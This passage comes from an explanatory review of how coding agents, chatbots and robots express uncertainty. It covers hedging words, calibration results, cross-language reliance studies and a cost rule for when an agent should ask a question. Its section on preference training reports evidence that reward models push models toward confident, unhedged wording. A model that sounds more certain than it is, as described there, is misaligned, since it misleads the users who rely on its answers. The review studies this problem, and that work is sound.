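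Mei and colleagues also had no version without a cue, so their study can't show whether the labels were better than no cue. U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, and the study can't show which of them helped most. It does give good reason to prefer a short, specific list to a label on every sentence. The ranking may also have had an advantage in the test, because GPT-5.4 supplied its training labels and helped identify the errors in the test answers, although a researcher verified those errors.

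### Supervising several agents

Neither of these language-model experiments tested hedges on someone supervising several agents, but a simple example shows the effect of limited checking. Suppose a programmer has 12 finished patches, an hour before a deadline and a test that takes 10 minutes. They can test six patches and must merge the rest unchecked. If 80% of patches are right, then on average 2.4 of the 12 are faulty and testing six at random would catch 1.2 of them.

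Now suppose the agents mark the half of the patches they are surer of, and the programmer tests the other half. If the marks have an AUROC of 0.70, like the labels the students saw when choosing vehicle plans, the tests will catch about 2.0 of the 2.4 faults. With an AUROC of 0.55, typical of the coding agents' estimates for finished patches, they will catch about 1.4. A good signal therefore helps a programmer who can't test everything much more than a weak one does. The weak signal still helps a little, though it saved no time for a programmer who could test everything.

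This assumes that a mark means the same thing from every agent. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches the highest average estimated chance of success but had the lowest success rate. A programmer who ran all three models and tested the least confident patches first would tend to leave Gemini's until last. Calibration therefore matters more when a programmer uses several agents, because they need to know how one agent's "fairly sure" compares with another's, as well as which of each agent's patches are more doubtful than the others. A person in a hurry is unlikely to work out that comparison from the notes.

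## How does an agent that talks differ from a robot with a display?

A confidence bar on an operator's screen is separate from the camera picture and always uses the same scale. An agent's hedge is part of its answer, has no fixed scale, and carries the social meanings that doubt has between people. Training can also make a language model sound more confident, however likely it is to be right. But unlike a bar, an agent can ask a question before it makes a mistake. Some robots speak, hesitate or call for help, so they have some of these traits too.

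### A hedge inside the answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the readers never saw.

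The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The models had a usable signal, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's journal publication, reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The evidence for that is weaker, because the researchers chose questions with a wide spread of model confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the token probabilities did much better on the same questions.

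In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording changed people's estimates in the expected direction. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

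A reader's confidence depends on the text around a hedge as well as the hedge itself. If a coding agent writes "I think this fixes the bug" above four tidy paragraphs about the cause, those paragraphs may raise the programmer's confidence more than "I think" lowers it.

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the ratings in which it happened to match. In those, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Like the user who can't read the translation, they had no better alternative, so a good hedge didn't help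 them choose.

Robots that signal through movement also mix the signal with the action. In Luo and colleagues' virtual street, pedestrians had to judge the hesitating car's confidence and its driving from the same motion. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that turns slowly towards a person before giving advice in which it has low confidence, but the person could easily think its motor was slow.

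### Words without a scale

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets probability words. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, "rare" means that a side effect occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients. The public's pooled estimate for "rare" was 10%, at least a hundred times higher.

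People also disagree about which phrases express a higher probability. In an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, over 5,000 people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely. Their readings varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40% to 50% chance. The participants were volunteers who had come across the quiz, but a less interested public is unlikely to agree more.

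These differences are large enough to change decisions. The programmer in the earlier example should merge a patch untested only if it is at least 83% likely to be right. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, "very likely" averaged 84%. A programmer who reads the phrase as 84% will merge the patch, and one who reads it as 75% will test it.

According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviews suggest that people differ in what they take "likely" to mean, but that each person is fairly consistent. One person might usually take it to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. Users could therefore learn how often a model is right when it says "likely", if the model uses the word consistently and they find out whether its answers were correct. Publishing a glossary helps less. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*,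 from the European Food Safety Authority, cites research in which a conversion table brought readers only slightly closer to the intended meanings.

Models use hedging words differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human readings of 115 expressions and used them to score the hedges that models wrote when told to express uncertainty. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Models also tended to use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people take them to mean.

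Duan and colleagues then worked in reverse, using each model's results to estimate what probability each of its words corresponded to. If a model's "probably" answers are right 90% of the time, software can treat "probably" as 90%. Engineers can relabel numbers in the same way. This relabelling helps a program that reads the model's output, but a person still reads "probably" in the ordinary way unless the software replaces it.

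### Describing a known risk

A model might choose poor words because it has a poor estimate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ruled that out by supplying the estimate. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions from another system, such as the risk of a flood. For each prediction, each model picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when a model put the terms in the right order and used all of them.

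GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only about one percentage point. When describing uncertainty, they kept to middling terms such as "somewhat certain". Stating the key figures outright in the prompt didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the problem to word choice rather than arithmetic.

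The poor uncertainty result is less serious than it looks because none of the predictions was very uncertain. By the paper's formula, even the most uncertain one had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A model that never called such a prediction "completely uncertain" was arguably right, but it lost points for not using the term. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the models against the spread of the predictions instead. The likelihood result shows that a strong model can use a fixed list of words almost perfectly when it has the number. GPT-5.4 also chose the same term every time it was given the same input.

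Robot displays that use words have a milder form of this problem. The operators of Conlon and colleagues' grid-navigation robot couldn't know what probability "good" confidence meant either, but the robot had only five labels, and it always used the same rule to choose the label in its informed reports. An agent's developers could limit it to a similar list of labels.

### The same hedge in another language

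Hedging also varies by language. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a reader may take "I think" as politeness rather than uncertainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how this affects reliance. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer the same 7,494 questions in five languages, and gave the models examples that prompted them to express their certainty.

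GPT-4o expressed certainty much as speakers of each language customarily do. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak, while strong ones made up 42% in English and 80% in Mandarin. When it expressed strong certainty, its answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese.

Bilingual volunteers, 45 for each of three language pairs, then saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers were also more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so they discounted hedges more in the language where the model hedged more.

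Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to get an "overreliance risk", the chance that a strongly worded answer is both wrong and followed. For GPT-4o, it is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This measure doesn't account for how often the model uses strong wording. GPT-4o does so in 42% of its English answers, so about 3.1% of all its English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and followed. The Japanese share would be higher only if more than about 27% of Japanese answers were strongly worded. A more secure finding is that the same people gave a hedge less weight in Japanese, so a developer who tests hedges only in English can't assume that they work in other languages. A robot display with a bar that drops from high to low avoids most of these differences between languages.

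### What a hesitant voice suggests

A person who says "Hmm, that's a tough one" before answering seems to be thinking hard. Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, tested whether a robot can give the same impression. Thirty-eight students read short puzzles aloud to a humanoid robot called Lucas over a video link. In one puzzle, James strengthens his heart if he does regular aerobic exercise, but he did not strengthen his heart. The robot offered an explanation, such as a congenital heart defect, and the student agreed or disagreed.

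For half of the students, the robot looked alert and opened with phrases such as "That's easy." For the rest, it narrowed its eyes, slanted its mouth and said things like "Huh, I don't know for sure." Students accepted 75% of the uncertain robot's explanations and 63% of the confident robot's. In a second experiment with 45 students, the effect appeared for explanations but not for logical deductions. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people take hesitation as a sign of deeper thought, which matters more when a question has several possible answers.

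The evidence is weak. The first result had a p-value of 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which would be 0.08 on the usual two-tailed test, although a fuller statistical model also gave 0.04. Students accepted 87% of the deductions overall, which left little room for hesitation to raise the figure. There was no neutral robot for comparison, so the difference may have arisen because students disliked a partner that called their puzzle easy. The explanations had no right answer, so accepting more of them wasn't a mistake.

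Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a hedge always lowers reliance. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer answers when the hedge "I'm not sure, but" was used. Those questions had yes-or-no answers that could be checked, while the robot offered one of several plausible accounts. A coding agent giving its best guess at why a server crashed has a task closer to the robot's, and a hedge that sounds thoughtful might make the guess more persuasive.

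Politeness adds another ambiguity. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people read "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Readers apparently assumed that the speaker was breaking bad news gently. So when a chatbot calls an illness "possible", it may alarm someone more if the illness is serious than if it is minor, even at the same probability. A percentage on a robot's screen gives people less reason to suspect tact, though Lucas, which has a face and voice, is much closer to the chatbot.

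### Should a model imitate human doubt?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that a language model should express uncertainty as people do, up to a point, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They reason that people will treat anything that converses as somewhat human, so a model's hedges should follow the conventions people already use to interpret each other. A model should use the same phrase for similar levels of confidence, adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explain why it is unsure. They also cite studies of human speakers in which confident speakers persuaded listeners at first but lost credibility after an error, while those who hedged kept more trust. They explicitly don't recommend making models seem more human.

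The main objection is that human-like doubt suggests self-knowledge the model may lack. When a colleague says "I'm not sure", listeners assume that the colleague has searched their memory and not found a clear answer. Kumaran's results suggest that a model's stated confidence tracks how likely it is to stick with an answer more than whether the answer is correct. The wording also changes with the setting. When Ulmer and colleagues asked the same questions in different imagined settings, the match between wording and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed. A person who hears familiar expressions of doubt cannot tell how well they match the answer's correctness.

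In the Lucas study, students accepted more of what the robot said when it furrowed its brow, even though all its replies were recordings and the expression reflected no thought.

But the objection applies more to imitating the manner of doubt than to the whole proposal. Consistent wording would make it easier for users to learn what a model's hedges mean, and a stated reason gives them something to check. To say "I could not run the tests", a model needs only an accurate record of what it did, not insight into its own mind. A programmer who reads "Hmm, this one's tricky" has to trust the model's inner assessment, and the coding agents' estimates for their finished patches were barely better than chance.

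### Does training favour confident wording?

Developers usually finish a chat model by training it on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the chat model will learn to leave hedges out.

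Suppose the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for any hedge. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then scores *p* on average without a hedge and *p* − 0.1 with one, so dropping the hedge raises the average score at every value of *p*, even for a wild guess. The Brier reward described earlier avoids this because the statement with the highest average reward depends on *p*.

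The claim that real training works like this rests largely on two studies that Ulmer and colleagues review. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that reward models scored plain statements above statements with phrases such as "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Models without preference training had a weaker bias towards confident phrases. In 2025, Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high certainty both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on preferences.

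In the first of these studies, the pressure was more towards plain statements than towards boasting. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so training would favour the form of answer that people question least.

However, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference training made models' token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they stated as a number. The same training may therefore discourage hedges in ordinary prose and still improve the number a model gives when asked.

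Results for newer models are also mixed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* converted the hedges in models' answers to numerical scores, first when the prompt was an ordinary question and then when it also included an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| | ECE, ordinary question | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, ordinary question | AUROC, told to hedge |
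|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Adding one instruction improved every figure, and Qwen's hedges went from useless to about as informative as the labels in the student vehicle experiment. The models evidently had more information about their errors than their ordinary prose conveyed. This fits the idea that training had suppressed their hedges but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't compare the models with versions from before preference training.

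In the 2026 test of risk wording, by contrast, all nine models defaulted to cautious terms when they described uncertainty. But they had to choose a term from a list to describe someone else's prediction, so they couldn't leave the hedge out. Preference training has probably discouraged unprompted hedges, and a direct request can bring some of them back. The evidence does not establish the broader claim that training makes models overconfident. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5 family, and their developers may have changed the training incentives.

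Alarm designers usually bias their systems towards warning too often. A display that computes confidence by a fixed rule does not adjust the result to please the operator, whereas a robot that speaks through a language model would inherit whatever habits the model acquired in training.

### When should an agent ask?

A hedge leaves the user to deal with the uncertainty after the work is done. An agent can instead ask about it beforehand. Let *e* be the chance that the agent will make a mistake, *C* the cost of fixing it later, *s* the chance that asking would prevent it, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user. Without a question, the expected cost is $eC$. With one, it is $k + e(1-s)C$. The agent should ask when the second is smaller, which simplifies to

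$$e \times C \times s > k$$

Suppose a coding agent has a 10% chance of misreading a request, redoing the work would take 30 minutes, and asking a question would prevent the mistake 80% of the time. Asking saves an average of 0.10 × 30 × 0.8 = 2.4 minutes of rework. If the question takes the programmer one minute, the agent should ask. If it takes three minutes because the programmer has to interrupt other work, the agent should proceed without asking.

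Now suppose the agent underestimates its chance of a mistake and puts it at 2%. By that estimate, asking would save 0.02 × 30 × 0.8 = 0.48 minutes, less than the minute that asking takes, so the agent stays silent. The programmer loses an average of 1.4 minutes per task and never sees why. An operator can learn to distrust the high figure that an overconfident robot displays, but the programmer can't distinguish an overconfident agent's silence from that of an agent with good reason to be sure.

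Under this rule, even an agent that can't distinguish its hard tasks from its easy ones benefits from good calibration. If it estimates a 10% chance of error on every task, which is its true average, it will ask every time and save a net 1.4 minutes per task. If it can also distinguish the half of its tasks that carry a 2% risk from the half that carry an 18% risk, it will ask only about the riskier half, and the average saving rises to about 1.7 minutes. Most of the benefit in this example comes from estimating the average error rate correctly, which is easier to fix than the ability to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

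The value of *s* depends on the source of the error. A question can clear up a vague request, but it is less likely to help when the agent has confused two similar functions and is confident in its choice, because it can't identify what to ask. The models in the puzzle game rarely asked questions.

The same tradeoff applies to robots that call for help. The takeover signal in Kunze and colleagues' simulator was a crude request for help. It interrupted a driver who was busy with a tablet, but a collision would have been far worse.

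### What a question does to the person who answers it

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an online experiment that an agent's question changes how carefully people read the result, as well as the agent's work. The rule accounts only for the change in the agent's work. In the experiment, 180 people were given everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one open preference. The assistant asked half of the participants about two of the preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

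Each participant did three tasks. In two of them, the assistant's answer broke one of the firm requirements. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit that preference but would arrive after the deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
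| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers that led to a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and reported less need to double-check. They did not trust the assistant more, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour, just as it did not for the operators of the 2013 robot.

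By the usual formula, d′ was 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, which is hardly a difference, while the bias moved from 0 to −0.38. The questions made people readier to accept answers in general. In this experiment, with two flawed answers for every correct one, that was a bad change. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would respond correctly to about 75% of answers after questions and 61% without them. (This counts every request to change a correct answer as a mistake, although some people simply wanted something else.)

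The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had raised. After questions, when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of the answers and named the error in 23% of cases. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37% of cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed a decision, it feels settled. But the parts with questions also followed the person's stated preference, while the other part followed a random one, and people may check a part less closely when it suits them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

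The rule should therefore also count the time lost to mistakes that people miss because the agent asked a question. Suppose the agent also has a 10% chance of making another 30-minute mistake that the question won't prevent. If asking makes the programmer 13 percentage points more likely to miss that mistake, as in this experiment, it loses about 0.4 minutes on average (0.10 × 0.13 × 30). The question in the earlier example would still be worth asking, but its net benefit would fall from 1.4 minutes to about 1. The 13 points come from shopping and travel tasks with no real consequences, so the figure for programmers could be quite different.

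Zheng and colleagues recommend that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked about, because people look at those parts least. The same inequality applies to these checks, except that *k* is now mostly computing time. An agent that has asked which database to use can test the finished code against that database without interrupting anyone, so even a 2% chance of error may justify the test.
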